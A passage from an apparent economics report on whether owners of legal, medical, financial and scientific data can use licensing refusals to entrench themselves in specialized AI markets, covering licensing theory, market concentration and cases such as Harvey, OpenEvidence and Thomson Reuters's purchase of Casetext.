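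The comparison leaves out the editorial material added to judgments. Ross bought judgments from Casemaker but still wanted Westlaw's headnotes to train its search engine. The comparison also doesn't show whether Casemaker's database was complete enough for a litigator.

The 2017 price no longer seems to be available. After a series of mergers, Casemaker's database belongs to Clio, which has refused to resume Ross's updates. Fastcase offered to sell its database to Alexi as recently as 2021, but Alexi couldn't afford it and took an annual license instead. A start-up today can get older reported decisions for free, thanks to Harvard, but would probably find it harder than Ross did to buy a complete and current set.

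### Customers' own files

Some of the most useful data belongs to the customers. A law firm's old briefs show which arguments its lawyers made and how judges responded. Harvey has partnered with PacerPro, which captures court filings as they appear and organizes them by case. According to *Harvey and PacerPro Announce Partnership To Connect Docket Data* (Ambrogi, 2026), Harvey can read a new motion alongside the earlier filings in the case and the firm's work on similar cases. Ambrogi is a paid adviser to PacerPro.

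A firm's files don't cover cases it never worked on, and they help a large firm more than a small one. Confidentiality also usually stops an AI company from using one firm's files to serve another. Hospitals and banks similarly have good records of their own patients or clients but little about anyone else's.

A rival can't buy an owner's usage records, such as search logs, but it produces its own as soon as it has customers. Harvey now has more than 3,000 customers, and OpenEvidence sees the questions that doctors ask it. A company's own records can substitute for the owner's only once it is already successful.

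### Partnership with an owner

In June 2025 LexisNexis and Harvey announced an alliance (LexisNexis, 2025). When a lawyer types a question into Harvey, Harvey passes it to LexisNexis's AI, which searches LexisNexis's cases and statutes, writes an answer, and checks the citations against Shepard's. Harvey then displays the answer. The feature became available to all Harvey users as a test version that August, according to Harvey's *Introducing Ask LexisNexis®* (2025). LawSites' *Legal AI Platform Harvey To Get LexisNexis Content and Tech* (2025) reports that users don't need a separate subscription to Protégé, LexisNexis's assistant.

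The customer gets most of what a license to the database would provide, but Harvey itself does not. According to the National Law Review commentary, which relies on people who had seen demonstrations, Harvey can't train on the documents or see how LexisNexis produces its answers. Harvey's answers from this feature can therefore be no better than LexisNexis's own. LexisNexis also sells Protégé directly to law firms, so Harvey depends on a competitor for an important part of its product.

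Harvey had about 335 customers when it announced the alliance, and its revenue now exceeds $400 million a year. That growth is weak evidence that the alliance is an adequate substitute, because much of Harvey's work, such as contract analysis, needs little case law. Harvey has also been finding other suppliers, and its chief executive told LawSites in 2025 that the company would need to "both build and partner." On December 1, 2026, Trellis (2026) announced that Harvey had added Trellis's collection of state trial court data, one of the areas where public collections are weakest.

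### Data generated by a model

A model can write new training text, such as the rephrasings that Thomson learned from. This works best when the raw material is public and only the editorial annotations are missing. Suppose ten million judgments each cite 15 earlier cases, and a model must read 2,000 tokens to label each citation in context. Labeling them all would take 300 billion tokens and cost $300,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. A lawyer spending two minutes on each citation would need five million hours.

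If the model mislabeled 1 percent, 1.5 million labels would be wrong, and somebody would have to find the errors that matter. Still, this is probably the biggest change in the economics of the editorial layer since West started writing headnotes. A summary that a model writes directly from a judgment should also avoid Ross's copyright problem, as long as nobody gives the model Westlaw's headnotes to imitate.

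Generated data is much less useful when the missing item is a fact. A model can't work out this morning's share price or an unpublished ruling it has never seen. Synthea, a free program from the nonprofit MITRE, generates fictional patient histories from published statistics and guidelines. Software developers can test a records system on them, but a model trained on them can learn only the patterns Synthea's developers put in.

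Protein structures are a partial exception. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on the program's own confident predictions for about 350,000 proteins, which made it more accurate. The rules of chemistry are the same for every protein, so a good prediction provides real information about an unmeasured one. Training on predictions is less likely to help with drug molecules unlike any in the public data, because the first predictions are more likely to be wrong.

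The table gives a rough judgment of where a rival could find a workable substitute today.

| Field | Raw material | Editorial layer | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes for reported appellate decisions; partly for trial court and older unpublished rulings | Partly: several new citators exist, but they have a short record | Yes, once a rival has many customers |
| Medicine | Yes for much of the literature; no for very large sets of patient records | Partly: guidelines are mostly free, but someone has to collect and reconcile them | Yes, once a rival has many users |
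| Finance | Yes for company filings; no for live prices, except from the exchange or its resellers | Yes for standardized accounts; no for ratings if a customer's rules name the agency | Partly: a newcomer sees little of what professional investors look up |
| Science | Partly for articles; yes for ordinary protein structures, no for many drug-bound ones | Yes for citation indexes, at least for some universities | Partly: public citations show which papers researchers rely on |

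## Why an owner refuses to license, and when refusal pays

A rival with no workable substitute for the data needs a license from its owner. The fourth premise of the entrenchment argument is that the owner will refuse because weaker competition in the AI market is worth more to it than license fees. Economists have a fairly simple test for whether this is true, and the result varies by owner.

### Four ways to withhold data

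Thomson Reuters refused outright to license to Ross. An owner can get the same result by naming a price nobody would pay, which Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, call a "constructive refusal".

An owner can also license its data but bar competing uses, a subtler approach than refusing outright. Fastcase's 2021 contract let Alexi use its case law for "internal research purposes" and prohibited any purpose "competitive with Fastcase", according to the law firm Proskauer. Such a clause lets an owner collect fees from customers who pose no threat, such as a law firm studying its own cases. But the clause can be hard to interpret. Fastcase and Alexi signed a year before ChatGPT came out, and Alexi says the parties never meant to rule out its AI product.

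Under an exclusive license, one AI company gets the data and the owner promises to keep it from the others. The owner doesn't need to sell any AI of its own. Until 2024, Harvard had a deal close to this with Ravel Law, which paid to scan the Harvard library's court reports.

Cutting off a rival after years of supply usually hurts it more than refusing at the start, because the rival has built its product around the data. The owner must also once have thought the arrangement worthwhile, so a withdrawal raises the question of what changed. In the Fastcase dispute, Alexi points to Clio's purchase of the database, while Fastcase blames a breach of the license.

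### When a license pays

An owner that sells its own AI product will license a rival only if the two companies together earn more than the owner would alone. If the owner's profit is M alone and A with the rival in the market, it needs a fee of at least M − A to make up for lost business. The rival won't pay more than B, its profit before the fee, so a deal is possible only if A + B is greater than M.

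| | Rival takes the owner's customers | Rival also brings new customers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's profit alone (M) | 100 | 100 |
| Owner's profit with a rival (A) | 70 | 70 |
| Rival's profit before the fee (B) | 20 | 40 |
| Lowest fee the owner would accept | 30 | 30 |
| Highest fee the rival would pay | 20 | 40 |

In the first case, no fee would leave both companies better off, but in the second, any fee between 30 and 40 would. New customers might be small law firms that can't afford the owner's product, or professionals in a country where the owner has no sales staff.

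Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, call the fee an owner earns from a license the revenue effect and the business it loses to the licensee the rent dissipation effect. For a sole owner, the lost business normally outweighs the fee, because one seller can usually make more profit from a market than two competing sellers. According to the abstract of Katz and Shapiro (1985), *On the Licensing of Innovations*, companies will not license major innovations, but equally efficient companies tend to license minor ones. If data works the same way, an owner is most likely to keep back the data that makes the biggest difference, so existing licenses are weak evidence about the most valuable data.

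An owner that sells no AI loses nothing when a licensee succeeds, so any fee is a gain. Arora and Fosfuri's model therefore predicts that research laboratories license more than manufacturers do. For the same reason, a merger between a data seller and an AI seller can end a license that was profitable before the merger.

### What a second owner changes

If a second owner would supply the rival anyway, the first owner's profit falls to 70 whether or not it refuses, so licensing for a fee of even 5 leaves it better off. The fee will probably be low because the rival can go to the other supplier.

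Two owners may both license even when both would earn more if neither did. In a textbook model, companies sell identical products and each chooses how much to sell. If a single seller would earn 100, two would earn about 44 each, three 25 each and four 16 each. The table shows what one owner earns when two owners with equivalent data both sell AI and each decides whether to license one start-up and collect all of its profit as a fee.

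| | The other owner refuses | The other owner licenses |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | 44 | 25 |
| It licenses | 50 | 32 |

Licensing pays more whatever the other owner does, so both license and end up with 32 instead of 44. Arora and Fosfuri point out that this gives owners a reason to collude against licensing. Two companies that have watched each other for decades might also refrain from licensing without any agreement.

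Alexi alleges that Westlaw and LexisNexis refused to license. Such refusals would be compatible with tacit restraint, but they could also have an innocent explanation under the model. Licensing becomes less attractive as products become more distinct, because a licensee then competes mostly with the company whose technology it uses. A start-up built on Westlaw's data would probably resemble Westlaw more than Lexis, so Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, would bear most of the loss.

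Rey and Tirole reach a similar result for an owner whose rivals could fall back on an inferior source. The owner may supply them with a limited amount, since it would rather sell to them than have them buy elsewhere. This plausibly explains LexisNexis's alliance with Harvey, which had the money to find or build another source and has since signed up other suppliers.

### The single monopoly profit

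Robert Bork and Richard Posner, leading figures in the Chicago School of antitrust, doubted that a monopolist over an essential input gains by also taking over the market that uses it. They argued that a single final product yields only one monopoly profit, which the monopolist can collect through the input's price.

Suppose lawyers will pay up to $100 a month for an AI research tool that costs $20 a month per customer to run. A data owner that is the only seller earns $80 per customer. If it instead licenses its data to competing toolmakers for $80 per customer, lawyers still pay $100 and the owner still earns $80. If one toolmaker can run the tool for $15, the owner can charge it $85, so refusing to license to that company would cost the owner $5 a month per customer.

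This differs from the earlier example, in which a rival's entry cost the owner 30, because the fee is different. A lump sum leaves the rival free to cut its price, while a charge per customer adds to the rival's costs and keeps the price up. An owner that can measure use therefore has much less reason to refuse. Measuring use is easy with retrieval, because every search passes through the owner's servers. With training, the licensee holds a copy of the data, and the owner has to trust the licensee's accounts. The Chicago argument thus gives more reason to expect owners to sell access than to sell copies.

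Rey and Tirole accept that there is only one monopoly profit to collect, but doubt that the owner can collect it without excluding somebody. Once it has licensed one company, it is tempted to license another, which makes the first license less valuable. Licensees foresee this and pay less. In the textbook model, an owner that could commit to limiting its sales would earn 100 from two licensees. If it negotiates with each licensee in secret, it earns 89 from two and 33 from ten. It can get back to 100 by licensing only one company, or by licensing none and selling the AI itself, because either choice removes the temptation to sell too much.

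In Rey and Tirole's analysis, a law requiring the same terms for every buyer can help the monopolist. If the owner can't offer the next licensee a discount, its promise not to flood the market becomes believable.

### Other reasons to refuse

#### Raising rivals' costs

The Chicago argument assumes a monopoly supplier. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) considers markets with several suppliers, where a company can gain market power by tying up enough of them. In one of its examples, Alcoa got electric utilities to promise not to supply other aluminum makers, apparently without buying any electricity from them. An AI company that bought several databases, or exclusive rights to them, would be doing something similar.

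Under Krattenmaker and Salop's test, the conduct must significantly raise competitors' costs in a way they can't avoid, and this must let the excluding company raise its own price. They imagine one of 25 makers of wooden matches persuading two suppliers of paper clips not to serve a competitor. The competitor can buy clips elsewhere or use staples, and even if it couldn't, 23 other companies would still make matches. A company that reviews contracts with AI and can't get a case law database is in roughly the competitor's position, but a company that writes legal memos for litigators may not be.

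The effect of a refusal also depends on the kind of cost it imposes. A company that is refused a license might spend about $10 million over ten years rebuilding a case law database from Harvard's scans, on the rough assumptions used earlier. That is a fixed cost, and Krattenmaker and Salop note that fixed costs usually don't affect the prices of companies already in the market. But they do affect a company's decision to enter. Refusing to license to Harvey would therefore do little to Harvey's prices, while refusing a start-up of Alexi's size could keep it out of the market. Lawyers would pay more only if the remaining companies were too few or too weak to hold prices down.

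Krattenmaker and Salop also warn of a "Frankenstein Monster" problem, in which tying up some suppliers can leave so few others that the remaining ones begin to coordinate. This worry is reasonable for American case law, where successive mergers put Casemaker, Fastcase and vLex under one owner and left start-ups with few other places to buy a ready-made database.

Liebeler, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that Krattenmaker and Salop's rule would ignore many efficiency gains, because it would count cost savings only if they directly lowered prices. An owner that keeps its data and AI in-house may well have such savings. For example, its editors can correct a faulty note the same day it causes an error in the AI's output. Krattenmaker and Salop thought that few claims of exclusion would pass their test.

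#### Protecting the database from a future challenger

An AI company that licenses a database today may later build a competing one. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) shows how a monopolist can keep its monopoly in later years by tying, which means selling one product only together with another. Waldman has linked the idea to the US government's case against Microsoft, a company that feared Netscape's browser would eventually weaken Windows. A database owner that supplies its data only inside its own AI product is also tying.

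This can make refusal sensible even when a license would pay today. Suppose a license brings the owner an extra 5 a year for five years, but makes the start-up 20 percentage points more likely to grow rich enough to build its own database, which would cost the owner 200. The license then earns the owner 25 but costs 40 on average.

Legora began by selling AI to lawyers and now has its own case law collection and citator, which shows why an owner might worry about such companies. But refusing to license data gives a well-funded rival more reason to build its own. Refusal works best against companies that could not have afforded to build the data anyway, and those companies threaten the owner least.

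#### Learning from users

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two companies whose products improve as customers use them. Each product has a starting value plus a learning bonus that grows with past sales up to a ceiling. Each period, the companies compete on price and one wins all the customers. If a product learns from its users as a group, the winner of one period pulls further ahead and wins every later period.

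In this model, a newcomer can sometimes succeed despite starting with less data. Suppose the incumbent's product is worth 60 without learning and the newcomer's is worth 70, and learning can add up to 30 to either. With full learning, the newcomer's product is worth 100 and the incumbent's 90. A newcomer with patient investors may therefore find it worthwhile to sell below cost until it catches up.

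Withholding data can prevent this by lowering the starting value of the newcomer's product. If that product is worth only 55 without a citator, it can never get past 85, and the incumbent keeps the customers and the records of what they do. Refusing to license could then be profitable for a long time, even if it looks unprofitable this year.

How far this applies to specialized AI is uncertain. Thomson Reuters does not train its model on customer data, so any learning there must come from indirect signals such as which features lawyers use. The argument applies better to OpenEvidence, which receives a great many questions from doctors. Hagiu and Wright also consider products that learn about each customer separately, such as an assistant that picks up a law firm's drafting habits. This kind of learning makes it harder for customers to switch. But customers know they would be better off if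 the losing company stayed strong, so the winner has to charge them less and earns less than it would from learning across all users.

### What refusal wastes

Any number of companies can use the same court records at once. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call data "nonrival" for this reason, and show that companies may still hoard it because they fear that a buyer will use it to displace them. Their example is software that diagnoses skin cancer. Each hospital could train it on its own patients' images, or everyone could train it on every hospital's images. Sharing the images would save more lives, but a hospital may gain too little from selling its own to bother.

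In their model every sale creates a record, and a company can use some of its own records and some of everybody else's:

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]Y

D is the data a company can use and Y is its sales. N is the number of companies, x is the share of its own records that the company may use, and x̃ is the share of the others' records that it may use. The weight α measures how much a company's own data matters relative to other companies' data. With ten companies and α = 0.5, D rises from 0.5Y with no sharing to 5.5Y with full sharing, eleven times as much data from the same sales.

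Diminishing returns make the benefit far smaller than that. If doubling the data raises output by 4 percent, sharing data among the ten companies raises output by about 15 percent, including the effect of the extra records that extra sales generate.

An owner deciding whether to license doesn't count the effect on customers. In the textbook model, refusing a rival raises the companies' combined profit from 89 to 100 but cuts customers' gain, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, from 89 to 50. Refusal is therefore profitable for the owner but reduces the total gain to companies and customers by 28.

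These figures leave out the cost of producing the data. Jones and Tonetti can mostly ignore that cost because their data is a by-product of sales. Tirole (2018) describes a general trade-off between lowering the price of something to spread its use and giving its owner a fair return. Suppose an editorial layer costs 60 a year to maintain. An owner that earns 100 alone can afford it. If a competitor got the same material free, each would earn 44, less than the layer costs, and the owner would do better to dismiss its editors. It would need a fee of at least 16 to keep them.

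The Ravel contract is an attractive compromise because the company that paid for the scanning got only a temporary commercial advantage in return. This arrangement suits old judgments, which need scanning only once, but it suits a citator much less well, because any version whose protection has lapsed is several years out of date.

The incentive argument applies to usage records too, even though they seem free. Companies often sell below cost early on to attract users and learn from them. Hagiu and Wright find that if companies expect a law to make them share what they learn, they may subsidize customers less, which could leave customers worse off. *Data-enabled learning policy implications* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) repeats this warning for policymakers.

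### What owners do

The table lists what the large owners have announced or offer as standard. Most contracts are private, and companies rarely announce when a deal ends, so some of the older terms may have changed.

| Owner | What it supplies, and on what terms | Exclusive? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters (law) | Does not license headnotes; connects its assistant CoCounsel to outside tools, including Claude | Not applicable | 2026 |
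| LexisNexis (law) | Harvey's users get AI answers drawn from US cases and statutes, with Shepard's checks | Not announced as exclusive | June 2025 |
| Wolters Kluwer (law) | US statutes and regulations to Legora | Not announced as exclusive | In place by 2026 |
| NEJM Group (medicine) | Journal text and images from 1990 onward to OpenEvidence, for several years | No; it also supplies Elsevier's LeapSpace | February 2025 |
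| JAMA Network (medicine) | Full text of JAMA and its sister journals to OpenEvidence, for several years | Not announced as exclusive | June 2025 |
| Elsevier (science) | Universities may mine subscribed articles for non-commercial research; commercial use needs a separate agreement | No | Policy since 2014 |
| Wiley (science) | Books and articles to several AI developers, for training and for search | No | From 2024 |
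| Taylor & Francis (science) | Content to Microsoft for an initial fee of more than $10 million and further payments to 2027, with limits on verbatim extracts | No | May 2024 |
| Bloomberg (finance) | Data feeds that customers run in their own systems, under private contracts | No | Standing offer |
| LSEG (finance) | Licensed data for AI agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools; later also through ChatGPT | No | October and December 2025 |
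| S&P Global (finance) | Company data and transcripts inside Claude | No | July 2025 |

The pattern fits the licensing condition fairly well. Wiley and Taylor & Francis, which have had much less of their own AI business to protect, sell text to developers. Wiley earned $40 million from AI licensing in fiscal 2025, according to *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), which supported Thomson Reuters against Ross. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which sell AI that competes directly with their would-be licensees, supply connections or finished answers instead.

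Scientific publishers also have weaker reasons to refuse a license. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) explains that one work adds almost nothing to a large training corpus, so the bargaining is over whole collections or access to them. But each publisher owns only part of the literature. If Wiley refused a developer, the developer could still train on other publishers' articles, and Wiley would lose the fee.

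Financial data companies license their data to AI developers without giving up their subscribers. A bank that wants S&P's figures inside Claude still generally has to pay S&P for them. The AI company supplies a new way to read the data, so it is more like the rival that brings in 40 than the one that brings in 20.

The LexisNexis deal looks similar, at least for LexisNexis. Artificial Lawyer's *LexisNexis + Harvey Announce Alliance* (2025) reported that Harvey sets the price and that LexisNexis's AI tools are available only to LexisNexis customers. Sean Fitzpatrick, who runs LexisNexis in North America and Britain, called the products complementary because nearly all of Harvey's customers already subscribed to LexisNexis. If he is right about that overlap, the alliance put few subscriptions at risk.

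LawNext noted that LexisNexis's parent, RELX, also invested in Harvey's $300 million funding round that month. An owner with a share in a rival recovers some of what it loses to that rival. But the whole round bought only about 6 percent of Harvey, which was valued at $5 billion, and RELX was only one of the investors, so that stake can't explain much.

None of the deals in the table gives one AI company exclusive rights, although Rey and Tirole's analysis suggests that exclusivity often brings the highest price. Perhaps each collection has too many partial substitutes for anybody to pay that price. Or owners may not yet know which AI companies will last, and so prefer to sell to several.

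The table can't show how common refusal is, because owners publicize their deals but not the requests they turn down. Ross's and Alexi's failed requests became public only because the companies ended up in court. The announced buyers are mostly large or well-funded companies, and nobody has published figures on how many start-ups ask for a license and what answers they get.

Harvey reportedly can't train on anything LexisNexis provides, so their alliance is poor evidence of a growing market for training AI on copyrighted works, though Aistars and colleagues cite it as such. They also argue in their brief that Westlaw's competitors write their own headnotes without much trouble and just have to bear the cost. If they are right, refusing to license headnotes protects Thomson Reuters from cheap imitation but not from a competitor willing to hire editors.

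## Whether specialized AI markets have become concentrated

The fifth premise of the entrenchment argument is that data owners keep control of the AI markets in their fields. An owner may have good reasons to refuse a license and still lose its market to a competitor. Sales figures offer an imperfect test of the premise.

### Concentration and entrenchment

A market is concentrated if a few companies make most of the sales. Competition authorities usually measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Since 2023, US merger guidelines have treated markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

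Medical "scribes" listen to a doctor's appointment and draft the clinical note. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, in *2025: The State of AI in Healthcare*, put Microsoft's share of this market at 33 percent, Abridge's at 30 and Ambience's at 13. The squares of these shares add up to 2,158. If six companies split the remaining 24 percent equally, they would add 96, for a total of 2,254. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so a deal between Abridge and Ambience would add 780. The guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 in a market this concentrated.

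Market leaders are entrenched when they are unlikely to lose their position. A company with 80 percent of sales isn't entrenched if good alternatives exist and its customers can leave at a month's notice. Ten companies with 10 percent each score only 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but all of them may be entrenched if switching suppliers costs a customer more than any rival could save it. The signs of entrenchment are leaders that stay the same for years, newcomers that stop growing, and price rises that don't drive customers away.

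The market for AI medical scribes is concentrated, but its leaders didn't get there by owning patient records. Abridge is a start-up, and Microsoft entered the market by buying Nuance, a maker of dictation software. For the fifth premise to hold, the market must be concentrated and the data owners must lead it because of their data.

### Where the market ends

The concentration index depends on which companies count as competitors. Authorities usually ask whether a single company that controlled a group of products could profitably raise their prices by about 5 percent. If it couldn't because too many customers would switch to another product, that product belongs in the market too.

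In its case against Clio, Alexi proposed two markets, one for comprehensive legal databases and one for AI legal analysis, according to LawNext. Three equal companies in the database market would score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The AI market is harder to define because legal research, legal AI and general assistants overlap. Claude and ChatGPT can search CourtListener's free case law, according to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Librarian Guide*. If lawyers would switch to these assistants when Westlaw raised its prices, that would be evidence for a very wide market. The line between a database and its search tool is also disputed. Ross argued that Thomson Reuters was forcing customers to buy the two together, but a federal judge dismissed the claim for lack of evidence, according to *Ross Antitrust Claims Over Westlaw Dismissed*.

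The table shows how much the definition matters. Its estimates come from Sacra, which researches private companies. Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* puts annual recurring revenue at $300 million for Harvey and $500 million for Clio in spring 2026, $100 million for Legora, and $205 million for Filevine in 2025. Sacra's *Harvey at $195M ARR* (2026) describes Westlaw and LexisNexis as a duopoly worth $5 billion a year. The last row splits that amount equally between them.

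| Companies counted | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Legora | Harvey, 75% | 6,250 |
| Plus Clio and Filevine | Clio, 45% | About 3,200 |
| Plus Westlaw and LexisNexis | Westlaw and LexisNexis, 41% each | About 3,500 |

All three versions are highly concentrated, but the leader changes from a company with no large archive to the owners of the two biggest archives. The figures are also crude, because they leave out small companies and lawyers' spending on general assistants, and they don't account for the large share of Clio's revenue that comes from billing and case management software. Any conclusion drawn from a single concentration figure for "legal AI" depends mostly on which companies were counted.

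### Law

New entrants have grown quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that Harvey grew from 40 to 235 customers during 2024 and passed $50 million in annual recurring revenue. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Hits $190m ARR + Building ‘Memory’ Personalisation* (2026) put that revenue at $190 million by January 2026, and it now exceeds $400 million. Sacra's *Harvey* reports that half of the 100 highest-grossing American law firms use Harvey. Legora doubled its revenue in the first four months of 2026.

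The entrenchment argument depends more on what lawyers buy these products for than on the totals. Sacra's 2025 coverage found that use of Harvey for transactions was accelerating while use for litigation lagged. Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens* reports that in-house legal departments bring in 42 percent of Harvey's revenue. Most of these departments do far more contract work than litigation. So the start-ups have grown fastest where case law matters least, which gives some support to a version of the premise limited to litigation research. But the lag may also reflect litigators' caution, since a judge can sanction them for citing a case that doesn't exist.

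Training models on legal text has not protected any company from competition so far. Sacra reports that better general reasoning models forced Harvey to scrap its own legal model. Thomson Reuters has now taken the opposite approach with its own model, Thomson.

The incumbents have kept growing. By Sacra's figures, Thomson Reuters's revenue rose 5.4 percent to $7.7 billion, an increase of about $395 million in a year, though only part of that came from lawyers because the company also sells tax software and news. Harvey added about $145 million during 2025. RELX reported underlying growth of 9 percent in its legal business for the first half of 2025, faster than the year before. So far, newcomers seem to have enlarged the market more than they have taken it from the incumbents.

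There is little evidence on prices because law firms negotiate Westlaw and LexisNexis contracts privately. The clearest change is among low-priced services. Casetext, a research service popular with small firms, used to charge $65 or $99 a month, according to Vaquill AI (2026), which sells a competing tool. Customers who want both case law search and CoCounsel, the assistant Casetext developed, now generally need a Westlaw subscription as well.

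### Medicine

OpenEvidence has grown even faster than Harvey. Its assistant is free to doctors and earns money from advertising, mostly by drug companies. When the company raised money at a $12 billion valuation in January 2026, it said that, by its own count, about 40 percent of American physicians used the assistant daily and revenue had passed $100 million a year. UpToDate, from Wolters Kluwer, costs an individual American doctor more than $500 a year, and Wolters Kluwer says over three million clinicians use it. Wolters Kluwer did not widely release an AI version until late 2025, two years after OpenEvidence began attracting doctors.

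OpenEvidence, a free product, reached a large share of the medical profession within about three years, which would be unlikely if the owner of the standard reference work were entrenched. But OpenEvidence grew with the help of licenses from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and JAMA. Its success shows that new companies can enter the market when some data owners license their content, but it is little evidence of what would happen if all of them refused.

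The market for hospital patient record systems, by contrast, is concentrated and entrenched. KLAS, a research firm that covers health technology, found Epic's system in about 42 percent of American acute care hospitals in 2024, with Oracle at about 23 percent and Meditech at about 15. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,518. Hospitals rarely replace these systems, since doing so takes years and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epic is now expanding from records into AI scribes. In August 2025 it announced its own scribe, built with Microsoft, that works inside the record. Until then, Abridge, which makes a competing scribe, had been a favored partner of Epic's. If Epic's scribe overtakes Abridge's, the most likely reason will be convenience, and Cosmos, Epic's pool of patient records, will have had little to do with it. Doctors already have Epic open,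 and their notes have to end up there anyway.

General AI companies entered the field in January 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic launched products for healthcare organizations within a few days of each other.

### Finance and science

Bloomberg has led the market for financial data for decades, with roughly a third of sales. A single subscription to its terminal cost about $32,000 a year in 2025, up a third from about $24,000 in 2019, while US consumer prices rose by about a quarter. Customers evidently accepted the increase. But traders also use the terminal's messaging system to reach each other, so a rival with identical data would still lack that network of users.

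AlphaSense, a search engine for company filings, analysts' reports and interview transcripts, passed $500 million in annual recurring revenue in October 2025. It got part of its data in 2024 by paying $930 million for Tegus, which owned a large library of interviews with industry experts. FactSet, an older and larger data company, grew by about 6 percent in its 2025 fiscal year. Anthropic has sold a version of Claude for financial firms since July 2025. This version reaches licensed data through customers' existing subscriptions, so it competes with the incumbents' software and analysis tools more than with their data.

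Scientific publishing was concentrated long before AI. Vincent Larivière and colleagues found in *The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era* (2015) that five companies published more than half of all papers in 2013. Elsevier's parent reported underlying growth of about 5 percent in its scientific business in the first half of 2025. Start-ups such as Elicit and Consensus, which search papers and summarize their findings, are far smaller than Elsevier. Google Scholar is free, and universities have never paid much for search tools that don't include the articles, so the start-ups' small size is not evidence of foreclosure. The leading tools for predicting protein structures, for which customers might pay a great deal, came from Google DeepMind and academic groups, none of which owned a private archive.

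### The share falls of February 2026

Stock prices also bear on the premise, because they reflect what investors expect data owners to earn over many years. On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Cowork, its assistant for office work, including one that reviewed contracts and sorted nondisclosure agreements. On February 3, shares of Thomson Reuters fell by about 16 percent, RELX by about 14 percent and Wolters Kluwer by about 13 percent.

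The plug-in consisted mainly of written instructions for the model and came with no case law, so nobody could have thought it replaced Westlaw. The investors who sold must have doubted that Westlaw's archive would protect the rest of the business, such as drafting tools and contract software, or keep up the number of lawyers who need a subscription. Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal forms and filing services to small businesses, fell by almost 20 percent on the same day, so much of the selling had nothing to do with databases.

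It is also easy to read too much into the size of the fall. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth its yearly profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate they expect. With a required return of 8 percent and expected growth of 5 percent, the company is worth 33 times its profit. If expected growth slips to 4.4 percent, it is worth 28 times its profit, about a sixth less. Investors could therefore have caused the fall by expecting growth to be permanently about half a percentage point slower, without predicting a collapse.

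Three weeks later, on February 24, Thomson Reuters's shares rose about 11 percent after Anthropic presented it as one of the companies building on Claude. The shares had fallen less than a month earlier, when Anthropic looked like a competitor rather than a supplier.

Private investors have kept backing companies without archives, such as Harvey, whose valuation rose from $11 billion in March to $15.5 billion in September. Sacra puts Harvey at about 44 times its revenue and Clio at 12.5 times, although Clio has owned one of the three big American case law databases since it bought vLex. Faster growth explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Tunguz (2026), an investor who compared Harvey and Legora with other AI companies, found that the premium followed a company's standing in its category rather than its growth rate. Investors would presumably pay less for Harvey if they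 thought a data owner could stop it by refusing a license.

### Buying the competitor

A data owner can also concentrate a market by acquiring competitors, without refusing anyone a license. In 2021 Ross alleged in an antitrust claim that Fastcase, Casemaker and Casetext had entered legal research but had "struggled to gain traction" against Thomson Reuters's Westlaw (Ambrogi, 2021, *In Latest Litigation Gambit, ROSS Files Antitrust Claim Against Thomson Reuters*). Clio now owns Fastcase and Casemaker, and Thomson Reuters owns Casetext.

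Casetext launched CoCounsel, an assistant built on GPT-4, in March 2023. That August, Thomson Reuters bought the company for $650 million in cash. Casetext then had more than 10,000 law firms and corporate legal departments as customers, according to Thomson Reuters (2023). Vaquill AI says the old Casetext research service closed on April 1, 2025.

On October 1, 2026, the Rubin Law Office of Carlsbad, California, filed a proposed class action over the deal. According to LawFuel's summary, the law office claims that Thomson Reuters, which lacked a generative AI product for Westlaw at the time, acquired the cheapest of its serious rivals and later closed it. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* likewise reports the central allegation that Thomson Reuters made the purchase to eliminate a rising rival to Westlaw. When it closed the deal, Thomson Reuters said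 the purchase supported a "build, partner and buy" strategy for bringing generative AI to its customers.

The phrase "killer acquisition" comes from *Killer Acquisitions*, a 2021 paper by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma about drug companies that bought projects in order to stop them. Projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs were less likely to continue after a purchase. By the paper's conservative estimate, 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions.

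Casetext only partly fits the definition. Thomson Reuters kept CoCounsel, the valuable new product, and used the name for its main AI assistant, but Casetext's cheap, month-to-month research service and its citator disappeared. Thomson Reuters can fairly say that it brought CoCounsel to far more lawyers than Casetext could have reached. The plaintiff can reply that Casetext had been adding AI to a low-priced service, and that small firms lost that combination.

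The case probably depends on what Casetext would have become. In 2021 even Ross thought it too weak to hold down Westlaw's prices, but that was before GPT-4. According to Alexi, Casetext also got case law from Fastcase, so if it had stayed independent, it might have faced the same cutoff as Alexi after Clio took over. Westlaw's prices for small firms before and after 2023 would be the most useful evidence. An increase only for customers of the size Casetext served would support the complaint much better than a general increase.

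### Older experiments with exclusive data

AI markets are too young to show the effects of exclusive data over a decade. Genetics has a longer record, including two cases in which exclusive control of the data ended abruptly enough for researchers to see what changed.

#### Celera's gene sequences

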